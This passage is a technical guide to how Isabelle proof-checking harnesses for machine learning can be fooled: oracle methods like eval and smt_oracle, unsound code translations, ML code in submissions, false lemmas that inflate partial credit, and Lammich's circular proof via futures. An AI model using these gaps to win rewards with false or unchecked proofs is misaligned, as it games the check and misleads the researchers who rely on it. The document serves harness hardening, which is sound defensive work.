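The `normalization` method uses normalisation by evaluation (nbe): it compiles the expression and the equations into a functional program, runs it, and translates the result back into logic. It also works on expressions with unknown parts. An Isabelle example file uses it to prove `[a, b, c] @ xs = a # b # c # xs`, where `@` joins two lists, `#` adds an element to the front of a list, and none of the variables has a particular value. In *Normalization by Evaluation*, Aehlig and Nipkow (2025) prove in Isabelle that whenever this algorithm finishes, its result is equivalent to the input. Their proof is about a model of the algorithm, so a user of `normalization` still has to trust the code that implements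 it and the compiler that runs it.

`eval` is the fastest method and works only on statements without unknowns, such as 42/12 = 7/2, the example in *Further issues*, a chapter of an older Isabelle manual. It translates the equations and the statement into Standard ML, compiles the program, and runs it. If the result is true, the oracle accepts the statement as a theorem. Otherwise the method fails. A program that crashes because it has no equation for some case also proves nothing.

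| Method | Works with unknowns | Speed | Trusted in addition to the kernel | Oracle tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `code_simp` | yes | slow | nothing | no |
| `normalization` | partly | fairly fast | the nbe code and the ML compiler | yes |
| `eval` | no | fastest | the code generator, its translations and the ML compiler | yes |

### What `eval` trusts

The code equations are theorems, so a user who finds a function too slow can prove a faster equation for it and tell Isabelle to use that one. Isabelle's code-generation manual calls this kind of change safe because, as long as the code generator is correct, the program can't return anything that the logic doesn't imply.

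That promise does not cover the `code_printing` command, with which users choose how a logical constant appears in the program. For example, they can print the logical "and" as `andalso`, Standard ML's equivalent, which makes the program faster and easier to read. Isabelle copies the text into the program without checking that it means the same thing. The manual describes these translations as "completely axiomatic" and advises users to avoid writing their own "at any cost". A wrong translation can make `eval` prove false statements. Its author may have meant only to export a program, because `eval` uses a version of the same Standard ML translations.

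Isabelle's distribution once contained such a mistake. MicroJava, a formal model of a small part of Java, had a handwritten translation for `wfrec`, the constant for recursive functions that are guaranteed to terminate. `wfrec` takes a relation under which the argument must get smaller at every call, and the translation left this relation out. In *consts_code wfrec*, an email to the other developers, Alex (2011) demonstrated the inconsistency with a theory and explained that the mistake did no harm because MicroJava didn't use the evaluation oracle. The newer code generator happened not to support the notation that made this translation possible.

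A proof by `eval` also depends on the compiler. Isabelle runs on a compiler called Poly/ML, and Isabelle's release notes from December 2025 mention a "serious problem" in how it shifted the binary digits of large integers to the right. The developers fixed it in the fourth release candidate for Isabelle2025-1, noting that it was relevant to generated code. Nobody has reported a false theorem from this bug. `eval` adds risk even though the kernel also runs on Poly/ML, because the kernel repeats the same few operations, while the author of an `eval` proof chooses which operations to run, and a model that makes millions of attempts will run some unusual ones.

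### Allow it or forbid it

The strictest policy is to reject every theorem with an oracle tag, but this also rejects many legitimate proofs. Users routinely recommend `eval` for calculations that the ordinary methods can't finish, and the machine-learning system ProofAug uses it too. A library may also contain a proof method that runs evaluation under another name, or a lemma proved by evaluation that thousands of later theorems cite. A model could then write a proof made entirely of kernel steps and get no reward because the proof cites a lemma that someone else proved by evaluation.

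An experimenter who allows `eval` also has to trust the code generator, its translations and more of the compiler. Allowing it makes the other tags less informative too, because an oracle's function returns only a proposition and the kernel has no record of which theorems the function used. If someone used `sorry` to prove a code equation and then ran `eval`, the result should have the evaluation tag but not the one for `sorry`. A harness that allows evaluation and forbids `sorry` therefore has to check the code equations separately.

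The Archive of Formal Proofs allows proofs by running compiled code. Its *Entry Submission* rules ban `sorry` and `smt_oracle`, an option that accepts an external solver's answer without replaying its proof. A linter, a program that searches source files for forbidden or undesirable patterns, catches most violations. The rules mention neither `eval` nor `axiomatization`. This is reasonable for the Archive, because referees read every submission and would presumably ask why an author had assumed the main theorem. A harness that used the same list of banned commands but had no referees would accept a file that assumed its main theorem.

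*Oracle Integration of Floating-Point Solvers with Isabelle* describes a tool that sends questions about floating-point arithmetic to outside solvers. If a solver returns the answer that a statement is true, the user can accept the answer without a proof, using the solver as an oracle, or have Isabelle try to find its own proof.

For machine learning, it seems best to forbid `eval` in the model's own text and allow the oracle tags that come from the library. The harness can distinguish them if it sets `Proofterm.proofs` to 1 both when it builds the library and when it checks the submission, because each record then shows where the oracle ran. It can also retry the proof with `code_simp` in place of `eval`. Many small calculations will still succeed, and their proofs need no additional trust. Large ones may run out of time, so this rejects some correct proofs.

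Sometimes a proof can use compiled code without trusting it. Isabelle's code-generation manual shows how to divide a 44-digit number by 7 this way. The compiled program finds the quotient, and the simplifier multiplies it by 7 inside the kernel to check that the result is the original number. If the program returned a wrong quotient, the check would fail. The resulting theorem has no tag. This works for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but somebody has to write a check for each kind.

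### Submissions that run ML

All of this assumes that the tags are accurate, but a submitted theory can contain its own programs. *TR my commented isabelle*, a guide to the system's internals, shows that the `ML` command gives a theory direct access to the Standard ML interpreter in which Isabelle runs. Makarius has remarked that user code of this kind is called a plugin in Coq (now Rocq) but is too ordinary in Isabelle to need a name. A harness that accepts only a proof and writes the rest of the file itself isn't necessarily safe, because the `tactic` method lets a proof contain ML code.

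The tag is part of the theorem, and the theorem is a protected value, so ordinary ML code cannot remove a tag or forge a theorem. But the code runs in the same process as the kernel and the harness's check, and that process also contains settings, printed output, files, and whatever the check itself relies on. For example, Makarius's test theory from 2019 changes `Proofterm.proofs` in its first line. He does this to record more detail, and Isabelle would record the names of oracles anyway, but the change shows that a theory can adjust the kernel's record-keeping while it runs.

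In HOL Light, a correct kernel gives little protection if the host language can be abused. A participant in a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz (2012) noted that Harrison had proved the kernel's logic consistent, but said he could still prove a contradiction in about five lines of ML "without leaving a trace". Isabelle uses a different language, so the same trick may not work there. Still, a tag check is good evidence about a submission without ML code, but much weaker if the submission contains any. There seems to be no published case of a model tampering with oracle tags.

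A separate checker can work without the tags. Roßkopf and Nipkow (2022), in *A Formalization and Proof Checker for Isabelle's Metalogic*, wrote a program that checks Isabelle's stored proofs step by step, proved the program correct, and ran it on several logics and theories. They describe it as inefficient, and it works only if Isabelle has stored the complete proofs. To protect against hostile ML code, the harness would also have to run the checker in a fresh process and compare the statement and axioms with its own copy. `eval` would then not help the model, because a theorem from an oracle has no proof steps to check.

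## Sledgehammer and the checking of external solvers' proofs

Sledgehammer, Isabelle's tool for calling outside theorem provers, relies on much more outside code than `eval` does, yet the proofs it suggests normally have no oracle tag. Isabelle uses the outside prover's answer as a hint and proves the goal again through its own kernel. If the answer is wrong, the second proof fails and Isabelle produces no theorem.

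Many machine-learning systems for Isabelle let the model write the main steps of a proof and call Sledgehammer for the tedious ones. Their harnesses have to distinguish between an external prover reporting success and Isabelle accepting the proof.

### From a goal to a suggested proof

The official manual, Blanchette's *Hammering Away* (2025), introduces the tool with this lemma:

```
lemma "[a] = [b] ⟹ a = b"
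  sledgehammer
```

The lemma states that if two one-element lists are equal, so are their elements. After a few seconds, Sledgehammer reports that four outside provers (E, CVC4, Z3 and Vampire) found a proof. For each prover, it prints the suggestion `by simp` and the time `simp` took, under a millisecond. The user clicks a suggestion to copy it into the file. Since `simp` is Isabelle's own simplifier, nothing that the four provers produced ends up in the theory.

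Sledgehammer first chooses which library theorems to send with the goal, because the provers can't handle the whole library. One filter, MePo, scores each theorem by the constants it shares with the goal, giving unusual constants more weight, then repeats this to find theorems related to those it has just chosen. Another filter, MaSh, uses machine learning on earlier proofs to predict which theorems will be useful. By default Sledgehammer combines the two rankings and sends between about 50 and 1,000 theorems, depending on the prover.

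Sledgehammer then translates the goal and the facts, since most of these provers work in first-order logic. The translation has to remove nameless functions such as λx. x + 1, for example by giving each one a name and a defining equation. It also has to express Isabelle's types in a form the prover can handle.

Several provers run in parallel, for up to 30 seconds by default. E, SPASS and Vampire assume that the goal is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. Zipperposition works similarly but supports higher-order logic. Z3, veriT and cvc5 are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which determine whether a set of formulas can all be true at once and have built-in procedures for arithmetic. They also start from the negated goal, and they prove the goal by showing that the formulas can't all be true. Their common input format is SMT-LIB.

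Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, explain that at this stage Sledgehammer requests only the formulas the prover needed for the contradiction, not a proof. This may reduce the hundreds of facts sent to a handful, and Sledgehammer tries to remove more by rerunning a prover on smaller sets. Finally, it tries Isabelle's own proof methods with the remaining facts, for one second by default, and suggests what works. Blanchette calls this trial run "preplay".

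### Proofs of false statements

An outside prover can work correctly and still return a proof of something false. Isabelle's type `unit` has only one value, so the library contains the theorem that any x and y of this type are equal. If the translation drops the types, the prover receives the statement that any two values are equal, and it can prove 0 = 1 in one step. The replay in Isabelle fails because the theorem applies only to values of type `unit`.

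In *Sledgehammer*, Paulson (2022) calls unsound translation the greatest flaw of the tool's original version, which regularly returned "proofs" that Isabelle couldn't run. *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* (2012) treats unsound translations as less serious, since Sledgehammer's output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted". Paulson now considers the problem completely solved. Users can still select unsound encodings, but the default is the most efficient sound encoding for each prover.

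A sound encoding needn't keep every type. A theorem about an infinite type, such as the natural numbers, can't imply that only one thing exists, so dropping the type is safe. The lighter encodings drop such types but keep the type information that stops the prover from deriving conclusions like 0 = 1.

The replay also protects Isabelle from bugs in the provers. Sledgehammer can send problems to provers on a server in Miami and store their answers in a directory for later use. A hostile server or a tampered directory could waste computing time, but Isabelle's kernel would still check any proof based on a false answer from either.

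### Finding the proof again with `metis`

If the simplifier and the other standard methods aren't enough, Sledgehammer often suggests `metis`, a small first-order prover inside Isabelle whose inferences all go through the kernel. `metis` receives the list of facts that the outside prover used, but not the steps of its proof. It then searches for a proof from scratch, which is much easier with five facts than with 500.

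The search can be unsound. By default, `metis` uses a translation that omits most type information, which makes it faster. If it finds a proof that works only without types, the kernel rejects the proof, and `metis` tries again with full type information. The LCF design makes the tool faster as well as safer here, because the search can use unsound shortcuts that would be unacceptable in a trusted program.

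`metis` is complete for first-order logic with equality, so it should eventually find any proof that E, SPASS or Vampire can find, but this may take far longer than anyone is willing to wait. Blanchette advises users to treat a seemingly endless run as a sign that the proof is too difficult for `metis`. SMT solvers pose another problem because their proofs can rely on built-in arithmetic, and a list of library facts doesn't include the steps `metis` would need to redo those calculations.

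### Following a solver's proof with `smt`

The `smt` method asks an SMT solver for a complete proof, called a certificate, and checks it step by step. Suppose the goal is q, and the available facts are p and p ⟶ q. The method sends both facts and the negated goal to the solver. In simplified notation, the certificate might look like this:

```
a1   p          fact
a2   p ⟶ q      fact
a3   ¬q         negated goal
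t1   ¬p ∨ q     implies, from a2
t2   q          resolution, from a1 and t1
t3   False      resolution, from a3 and t2
```

Isabelle first checks that a1, a2 and a3 are formulas it sent. Each later step names a rule, and Isabelle has a small tactic for nearly every rule. The rule `implies` rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B". For step t1, the tactic can take this as a general theorem, put p for A and q for B, and combine the result with the assumption p ⟶ q:

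```
p ⟶ q ⊢ p ⟶ q                  from the kernel's assumption rule
      ⊢ (p ⟶ q) ⟹ (¬p ∨ q)     from the general theorem
p ⟶ q ⊢ ¬p ∨ q                 from the two lines above
```

If the solver had written ¬p ∨ r in step t1, the general theorem wouldn't have fit and the method would have failed. The last step produces the theorem that p, p ⟶ q and ¬q together imply False. From this, Isabelle derives the user's goal, q, under the two original assumptions.

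cvc5's native format has a single rule for this argument, which takes p and p ⟶ q and returns q. Lachnitt and colleagues use it to illustrate the work of translating cvc5's proofs into Alethe, the format that veriT already used and Isabelle could already read. Alethe has no such rule, so the translation needs both `implies` and `resolution`. The resulting proofs are longer.

In principle, a certificate spares Isabelle the search that `metis` does, but some steps are too large to check directly. One common step replaces "for every x there is a y" with a function that picks a suitable y for each x. Isabelle has a method for such goals, `moura`, which is mainly for those that come from Z3 and calls general tools such as `auto`, `metis` and `blast`. Alethe also has a rule, `lia_generic`, with which a solver can assert a fact about integer inequalities without any hint of how to check it, so Isabelle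 has to find a proof itself.

Solvers under active development also keep changing their rules. cvc5 has hundreds of rules for simplifying expressions, and earlier proof checkers had to accept them unchecked. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues (2024) built IsaRARE, which translates these rules into Isabelle lemmas, so a wrong rule would become a lemma that nobody can prove. Once somebody has proved a lemma, `smt` can use it to replay the corresponding step.

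### How often the replay succeeds

Sascha Boehme and Tjark Weber pioneered this kind of replay in 2010, with Z3. Fleury and Schurr (2019), in *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, reported that Sledgehammer regularly suggested their veriT version as the fastest way to prove a goal. *Reliable Reconstruction of Fine-Grained Proofs in a Proof Assistant* describes an improved version that halved Sledgehammer's failure rate and reduced checking time by 13%. These failures are inconvenient but not dangerous. *Alethe* (2021) explains that when one occurs, the outside tool has found a proof that Isabelle can't import, so the user has to write one by hand.

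Lachnitt and colleagues published the newest figures in 2025. They took 5,000 goals from 50 files in the Archive of Formal Proofs and sent each to cvc5 and veriT with 16 to 1,024 facts. The solvers had five minutes per problem, and Isabelle had 20 minutes to replay each proof.

| Facts sent | Proofs by cvc5 | Replayed | Proofs by veriT | Replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,327 | 1,326 (99.9%) | 1,305 | 1,295 (99.2%) |
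| 128 | 2,524 | 2,508 (99.4%) | 2,331 | 2,307 (99.0%) |
| 1,024 | 2,924 | 2,906 (99.4%) | 2,607 | 2,560 (98.2%) |

Isabelle replayed more than 98% of the proofs, even in the worst case. Many of the failures were timeouts on steps with little or no justification, so a failed replay is weak evidence that the solver was wrong.

Twenty minutes is much longer than most users or training programs would wait. In a second experiment, Lachnitt and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on Isabelle's HOL Library and allowed 10 seconds for each call to `smt`, including the solver's own work. Of 267 calls, veriT succeeded on 257 (96%), cvc5 on 243 (91%) and Z3 on 119 (45%). At least one of the three succeeded on 263. Isabelle had replayed a larger share of cvc5's proofs in the first experiment, but cvc5 came second here, probably because its proofs take longer to replay. On the problems that both cvc5 and veriT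 solved with 1,024 facts, Isabelle took an average of 1.3 seconds to replay a cvc5 proof and a third of a second to replay a veriT proof.

The choice of solver also depends on the Isabelle release. Blanchette (2025) pointed out to the other developers in *Architecture problem* that Isabelle could use cvc5 to find proofs but could not replay them. In October 2025, Blanchette tried `smt (cvc5)` in the development version on the lemma that a = b implies f a = f b, and got an error about an experimental option. Hanna Lachnitt replied that the work wouldn't be ready for the first release candidate of Isabelle2025-1. Nipkow and colleagues list cvc5 replay among the changes in Isabelle2026.

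Isabelle can replay Z3 proofs only from a very old version of the solver. In 2025 Blanchette suggested that the developers might drop this support, because Z3 had changed over 11 years and its new proofs would be hard to handle. Isabelle2026 still includes Z3 4.4.0. According to Makarius, it now has a Z3 build for ARM Macs but none for Linux on ARM. A proof that needs Z3 could therefore work on a researcher's ARM Mac and fail on the ARM Linux server that computes the rewards.

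### Trusting the solver with `smt_oracle`

The option `smt_oracle` skips the replay. When it is on, `smt` accepts the goal as a theorem if the solver reports that the facts contradict the negated goal. The option is off by default in Isabelle/HOL.

Older releases were less strict. According to a comment in an old version of Boehme's source code, the connection to SMT solvers ran "in general" as an oracle, with the solvers fully trusted. Since Isabelle2018, calling `smt` with a solver whose proofs Isabelle can't replay, such as CVC4, stops with an error if `smt_oracle` is off. A theory can still turn the option on in its own text.

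Checking the theorem is therefore safer than checking the option. *Oracle Integration of Floating-Point Solvers with Isabelle* confirms that theorems proved only by an external solver carry an oracle tag, which `thm_oracles` lists.

With `smt_oracle` on, an experimenter has to trust the translation as well as the solver. According to a blog post on the project's website (cvc5, 2024), the approach depends on Sledgehammer translating every constant, type and operator correctly. Replay limits the harm from a mistranslation to a useless certificate, because the final theorem still has to match the goal in Isabelle. Without replay, Isabelle accepts the original goal even if the solver proved something else. The experimenter also has to trust the installation, because Isabelle locates each solver through an environment variable, and anyone who can change that variable can choose the program whose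 results Isabelle accepts.

Lachnitt and colleagues also built a tool, `check_smt`, that has the opposite weakness. It reads a problem from an SMT-LIB file and a certificate from another file, and replays the certificate in Isabelle, so people can use Isabelle as an independent checker for solvers. But the target statement is the one in the problem file, and Isabelle can only prove the parser's translation of it. For example, the parser turns "x xor y" into ¬(y = x), which is correct for truth values. If it had dropped the negation, Isabelle could have proved a valid theorem about a different problem.

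| Method | If the solver's answer is wrong | If the translation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `metis` | replay fails | replay fails |
| `smt` with replay | replay fails | replay fails |
| `smt` with `smt_oracle` | possible false theorem, tagged | possible false theorem, tagged |
| `check_smt` | replay fails | possible theorem about a different problem |

The last row assumes that the certificate has no gaps. For debugging, Lachnitt and colleagues cut certificates into pieces and mark the missing parts as steps to trust, which Isabelle skips in the tests. A harness that rewards a model for writing certificates should reject any that contain such marks.

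The Archive of Formal Proofs bans `smt_oracle` but allows `smt`, which many of its proofs use. When Rodríguez Caballero asked about the ban on the Isabelle mailing list, he mentioned a style guide by Gerwin Klein that recommends avoiding `smt` in proofs that people will have to maintain for a long time.

### A proof that needed a fast computer

On 15 July 2025, one entry in the Archive stopped building. In *SMT reconstruction failures*, Huch (2025) traced the error to line 6705 of a file about matrix algorithms, where an `smt` proof had to show that two matrices have the same top left entry. The proof worked again when he removed the time limit on individual replay steps.

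Paulson had also noticed the failure, but the same session succeeded on his own computer. Makarius couldn't reproduce the failure either until he lowered the limit from the default of 10 to 3, because both his computer and the build cluster were too fast. He then searched through recent changes and found the cause in one he had made on 11 July, which affected how Isabelle stores the rules for its general-purpose automation. On 21 July, he restored the old order of the rules, and the problem went away.

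A replay step had become slower because the automation tried its rules in a different order, and whether it finished in time depended on the computer. The proof itself had not changed, and nobody had found an error in it. Huch suspected that the change in rule order had only exposed an older problem, since scheduled builds had had unexplained `smt` failures before.

Blanchette thought that removing the time limit, the obvious remedy, might cause a different problem. If the replay code tries one approach until time runs out and then switches to another, it might never reach the second without a limit, and even a longer limit could make a working proof fail. Blanchette didn't know whether the code worked this way, and suggested trying it out.

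Time limits don't explain every failure. Brandon Bohrer reported `smt` calls that failed after about 0.2 seconds and usually worked on a second or third attempt. Dominique Unruh had a theory that worked on Linux but failed on Windows because of a veriT proof. On the same Windows computer, parts of Isabelle's own library built only after several attempts.

### What a harness should count

If an experimenter counts a success as soon as Sledgehammer reports that a prover found a proof, false proofs caused by unsound translations or solver bugs can count as successes, because Isabelle has not yet caught them by replaying the proof. Sledgehammer's test options distinguish the outcome `some`, meaning that it found a proof, from `some_preplayed`, meaning that Isabelle also ran the suggestion successfully. If the user sets the preplay time to zero, Sledgehammer prints suggestions that Isabelle has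 not tried.

Even a successful preplay may prove only part of the theorem. By default Sledgehammer works on the first subgoal, and a proof by induction usually has at least two. The harness should therefore insert the suggestion into the file, remove the call to Sledgehammer, and build the whole theory. Removing the call also keeps the final check from depending on what Sledgehammer finds on a second run.

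MaSh learns from the theories it processes and stores what it has learned on disk, so Sledgehammer may choose different facts for the same goal later in an experiment. Two models tested one after the other on the same machine may therefore get different help from Sledgehammer. Experimenters who want a fair comparison can reset MaSh before each run or use only MePo, which doesn't learn.

Sledgehammer can also make partial credit misleading when a model writes an outline with several gaps and is rewarded for each one that Sledgehammer fills. Suppose the first gap is a false lemma, which the model has closed with `sorry`. The rest of the file can use this lemma as a fact, and if it contradicts the library, any statement follows from the two together. Sledgehammer can then fill all the other gaps, and the replay succeeds because each step follows from the facts it uses. The harness would report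 that only one gap remains, although the proof is worthless. Checking the finished theorem's tags would catch this, but by then the partial credit has already been used in training.

Sledgehammer's `falsify` option can detect some of these cases. It looks for a contradiction between the goal and the background facts, and sometimes it finds that the facts contradict each other even without the goal. Blanchette mentions flawed axioms and flawed lemmas introduced with `sorry` as likely causes. An experimenter could run this check on each outline before awarding credit. A contradiction is a good reason to withhold credit, but if Sledgehammer finds none in 30 seconds, the facts may still be inconsistent.

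False rejections call for different precautions. Running dozens of Isabelle processes on each machine in a training cluster can slow them all down, so the same correct `smt` proof may earn a reward when the cluster is quiet and none when it is busy. The model may learn to avoid `smt`, or to prefer whatever finishes quickly on that cluster. Retrying a rejected proof helps with random failures like Bohrer's. It wouldn't have helped in the July 2025 case, where the computer was always too slow. There, the experimenter would have had to relax the time limit for individual steps and rely on a limit for the whole build.

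## Parallel proof checking and the circular proof of 2016

Isabelle handles large files partly by checking many proofs at once on separate processor cores. Later text can therefore use a theorem before Isabelle has finished checking its proof. A harness that reads the result before all the checks finish can reward a failed proof.

### Promises and joins

Isabelle spends most of its running time checking proofs, but the text after a theorem usually needs only the theorem's statement. *Parallel Proof Checking in Isabelle/Isar* (Wenzel, 2009) describes how this lets Isabelle check proofs in parallel. When Isabelle reaches a proof, it "forks" the proof, meaning it queues it as a separate task and moves on to the next statement. A big project can produce thousands of these tasks. On a four-core Mac, the best of Wenzel's test sessions ran three times as fast as without parallelism.

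Isabelle's ML code manages the tasks through futures. A future is a handle for the result of a calculation that may still be running. `join` waits for the calculation to end and returns the result. If the calculation failed, `join` raises the error, so a program that never joins a future never receives its error.

The kernel had to change too, because it can't derive a theorem B from a theorem A that doesn't exist yet. It now issues a numbered promise for A, which later proofs can use like an axiom:

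```
promise 7    A    its proof is still running
theorem      B    derived from A, depends on promise 7
delivery     A    the finished proof, depends on no promise
theorem      B    promise 7 fulfilled, depends on no promise
```

When the proof of A arrives, the kernel checks that it proves the promised statement, with no leftover assumptions and no axioms that B's theory lacks. The kernel also checks that the proof depends only on lower-numbered promises, so the proof of promise 7 may depend on promises 1 to 6, but not on promise 7 or any later one. Without this rule, A and B could each depend on the other, and both would count as proved.

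Wenzel admits what he calls a minor drawback: "entities of type thm may contain holes that might fail to be filled". In Milner's design, the type alone guaranteed that a value was a theorem, but in Isabelle the guarantee is complete only after a final join has confirmed every promise.

### A false theorem on the screen

A beginner ran into the consequences with a short proof by induction, as Weisberger (2022), in *qed succeeds in Isar proof with error*, relates. A lightly rewritten version looks like this:

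```
theorem equals_next: "n = Suc n"
proof (induct n)
  case 0
  show ?case by auto
next
  case (Suc n)
  then show ?case by auto
qed
```

`Suc n` means n + 1, so the theorem states that every natural number equals the next one. In the first case, `auto` has to prove 0 = 1 and fails. In the second case, it has to prove n + 1 = n + 2, which follows from the assumption n = n + 1, so it succeeds.

Isabelle marks the error in the first case, but at `qed` it shows no error and prints `theorem ?n = Suc ?n`, where the question marks mean that n can be any number. The `thm` command, which displays stored theorems, prints the same line. Mathias Fleury, who worked on replaying veriT's proofs, explained that "Isabelle is optimistic" because, to work in parallel, it has to assume that the earlier steps will finish without errors. Another user, Lukas Stevens, pointed out that `isabelle build` would reject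 the file.

Later proofs in the editor can use the false theorem to derive anything, because it contradicts the library. If a model wrote this lemma and then derived its target from it, Isabelle would report a single error, possibly hundreds of lines above the target, and the target itself would look proved. A harness that checks only the messages at the target, or prints the theorem by name, would count this as a success.

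The display can also mislead. Lars Noschinski reported that his screen read "No subgoals!" just before `qed` failed with four subgoals left, and Makarius (2012) replied in *jEdit*. In 2013, Joachim Breitner found that after a one-line proof failed, Isabelle carried on if the failed lemma had no name, but reported a further error at the next lemma if the failed one was named. Makarius explained that Isabelle had forked the proof, while the step that attached the name ran in the main sequence and failed there. He suggested setting `parallel_proofs` to 0 instead of the default 2, which would mostly restore the older behaviour but make checking slower.

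### When a harness can count a success

*READ-EVAL-PRINT in Parallel and Asynchronous Proof-checking* (Wenzel, 2013) describes how Isabelle, in a batch build, forks the proofs from all the theories in the session and then joins them all. The harness has to wait for the build to exit and read its exit status. Messages printed before then aren't enough, because a proof that will fail may still be in the queue.

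If a proof runs forever, so does the join. According to *syntax errors cause hanging*, a thread on the developers' mailing list, when somebody interrupts a stuck run, the join returns the errors found so far but leaves out the interruptions. The list of errors may therefore be empty even though a proof never finished, so a harness that stops a slow run should record a failure whatever the list contains.

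Interactive harnesses need more care. Isabelle includes a server that other programs can use to load theories and follow their progress. According to Isabelle's manual chapter *Theory Server*, each theory has a status with several fields. The field `ok` means only that no command has failed so far, so Weisberger's theory would be `ok` until the first `auto` failed. Another field, `consolidated`, means that the outermost commands have finished or failed and that Isabelle has checked the final `end`, so it can be true of a theory full of errors.

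A harness should require both fields to be true, with no commands still running or unprocessed. It should also check the `canceled` field, which shows whether an interrupt stopped a command, perhaps because the computer ran short of resources. An interrupted run is worth retrying. A 2018 change to the manual by Isabelle's developers defines success for `use_theories`, the server's command for loading theories, as the theories having "terminated" or been consolidated. This also doesn't show whether the proofs worked.

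Even a clean status may not be enough to justify a reward. In December 2016, Peter Lammich, an Isabelle user and tool developer, found that the editor never seemed to check promises. He wrote a theory in which the delivered theorem differed from the promised one. The editor accepted it and let another theory import it, but the batch build rejected it. Makarius (2016), in *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy*, replied that this was expected, because editing has no point at which checking is final. He planned to make the two modes converge eventually, with editing much stricter and the batch build slightly less strict. The server uses the same document model as the editor, so it may well have the same problem. It is safer to use interactive checking for quick feedback during a proof search and to run a batch build before giving the reward.

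The number of threads can also change whether a theory passes. Kappelmann (2024) posted a theory that passed in the editor and in a single-threaded build but failed in a multi-threaded one. His tactic had returned a theorem about Q where the goal mentioned λx. Q x, the same function written differently. The parallel build compares promised and delivered statements more strictly and didn't accept the two forms as equal. Makarius found the same behaviour in the previous four or five releases and suspected that the tactic broke the rules for tactics. Changing the tactic fixed the problem. No false theorem was involved, but a harness should use the same number of threads throughout an experiment.

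Lammich (2013) loaded a theory in Proof General, an older editor interface, and saw it marked as processed although an ML command in one of its imports was still looping. Makarius traced this to a missing join, the step that waits for a task to finish, and repaired it. He argued that the theory was formally correct, since the looping command was unconnected to any theorem, but that in practice Isabelle should join every task a theory starts. Anyone who writes a custom theory loader for a training run could make the same mistake.

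After this wait, the harness has established only that nothing in the file failed. Meldgaard asked how to get a yes-or-no answer from Isabelle on the command line. The reply recommended the return code but warned that an empty theory always passes. The harness therefore still has to find the target statement among the theorems. With Isabelle2025-1, the release that Makarius replaced, it also has to look for `sorry`.

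### A theorem justified by its own promise

The batch build's final join was itself faulty for several years. On 3 December 2016, Lammich sent the developers a theory containing a circular proof (*Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy*, 2016). Every version from Isabelle2015 to the latest release candidate accepted it, even in batch mode. The theory used the function `prove_future`, which returns a promised theorem at once and runs the proof later. When Lammich's proof ran, it used the promised theorem to prove itself. This works for any statement, true or false. Makarius tried Isabelle2013 and Isabelle2014 and got the same result.

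The numbering rule should have prevented this, since a proof that depends on promise 7 can't fulfil promise 7. Ondřej Kunčar found that Isabelle detected the cycle if he removed a call to the function that names a finished theorem. That function seemed to drop the theorem's list of promises. If so, the delivered theorem appeared to depend on no promises, and the numbering rule did not reject it. Makarius attributed the problem to a conflict between promises and Isabelle's code for storing proofs, which includes the naming function.

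Another safeguard should have caught the cycle later. Before Isabelle finishes a theory, it consolidates the theorems by going from each theorem to those its proof used, then to those that their proofs used, and so on, and waiting for all of them. On a circular proof, this should never end, so the build hangs. That is a crude way to signal an error, but Wenzel had published it as the intended behaviour. On 16 December, he reported that an earlier code change had lost part of this step and a second had broken something related.

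His repair, wenzelm (2016), *consolidate nested thms with persistent result, for improved performance*, also shows why the remaining code could miss a cycle. The old function recorded the theorems it had visited and skipped any it met again, so if a chain of theorems led back to its start, the function would stop there without reporting an error. In the new code, each stored theorem has its own consolidation task, which has to complete the tasks of the theorems used in its proof. A circular theorem's task therefore has to wait for itself. Isabelle saves each result, so non-circular theorems are consolidated only once. The kernel always consolidates before it fulfils promises.

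With the repair, a circular proof prevents the build from finishing, which is another reason to count timeouts as failures. Makarius initially decided that the flaw wasn't relevant to the Isabelle2016-1 release because older versions had it too. A project that still uses that release or an earlier one may therefore not have the repair.

### Lammich's complaint and Makarius's reply

Lammich had built the example out of curiosity, but he was also thinking about tools that store proved theorems for reuse. He found it "a bit scary" that his first naive attempt to trick Isabelle had worked immediately. He objected that soundness shouldn't depend on whether users and tool authors write correct multithreaded code, especially as tools were increasingly using it. He doubted that the example relied on an accident of timing, and expected it to also work with properly synchronised threads.

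He also asked for a simple coding rule that would exclude the problem, such as never keeping theorems in memory that a program can overwrite. Makarius answered that user tools had largely stopped using such memory over the previous ten years. Lars Hupel then counted 48 uses of one feature that provides such memory in Isabelle's tools directory and 181 in the directory for higher-order logic. These counts don't show that any of the code was unsafe, and Makarius pointed out that existing tools had never triggered the flaw. He argued that code like Lammich's would cause so many other problems that it was unlikely to end up in a working tool.

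Makarius had known since 2007 or 2008 that circularity was "in theory" a "vector for attack". He had added checks against it but considered the area unfinished. After the repair, he wrote that lapses of this kind "belong to the normal routine in Isabelle". He wanted people to stop repeating the usual story about LCF and its kernel, and called Isabelle "an increasing approximation of ultimate perfection".

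This is a fair description of how large programs develop, and it probably reassured people who write ordinary tools, but it is less reassuring for machine learning. A tool has to work on many problems and keep working, whereas a reward exploit only has to get one file past one check. The difficulties that Makarius expected to discourage such code wouldn't matter for a model that is rewarded as soon as the build succeeds. Lammich's complaint therefore matters more when a model writes the file than it did in 2016.

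In a related mailing list discussion, Randy Pollack asked whether anything could check Isabelle proofs independently. Makarius wanted a separate checker in a different programming language, and Tobias Nipkow reported that Isabelle's existing tool for replaying stored proofs rejected the circular one. That tool isn't fully independent, because it shares much of its code with Isabelle, but it would have been enough to catch this proof. A check for oracle tags probably would have missed it, because the proof used no oracle.

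### The access a model would need

An ordinary proof can't reproduce Lammich's trick. Isabelle itself creates the promises for such proofs, and a proof can't cite the lemma it proves because the lemma's name becomes available only after the proof. The trick requires a program that obtains the promised theorem and passes it back as the proof. A model that can only choose from a list of standard proof methods, or write proof text without ML code, can't do this unless a tool that is already loaded does it for the model.

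A model could use the trick if it submits whole theory files and the harness permits ML commands, or if it submits only the proof but may use the `tactic` method, as Kappelmann's example does. It would have to know or discover how Isabelle's futures work, so it is unlikely to find the trick by chance. However, Lammich attached his theory to a message on a public mailing list, so a model could have seen it in training. Nobody seems to have reported a model using the trick.

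The simplest defence is to reject submissions that contain ML code. If an experiment needs ML, the researchers can keep Lammich's theory as a test and confirm that their own release doesn't accept it. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade, because the code keeps changing. In August 2021, for example, Isabelle's developers removed a call to consolidation for theorems without pending promises. It is unclear from the change whether this affects the detection of cycles.

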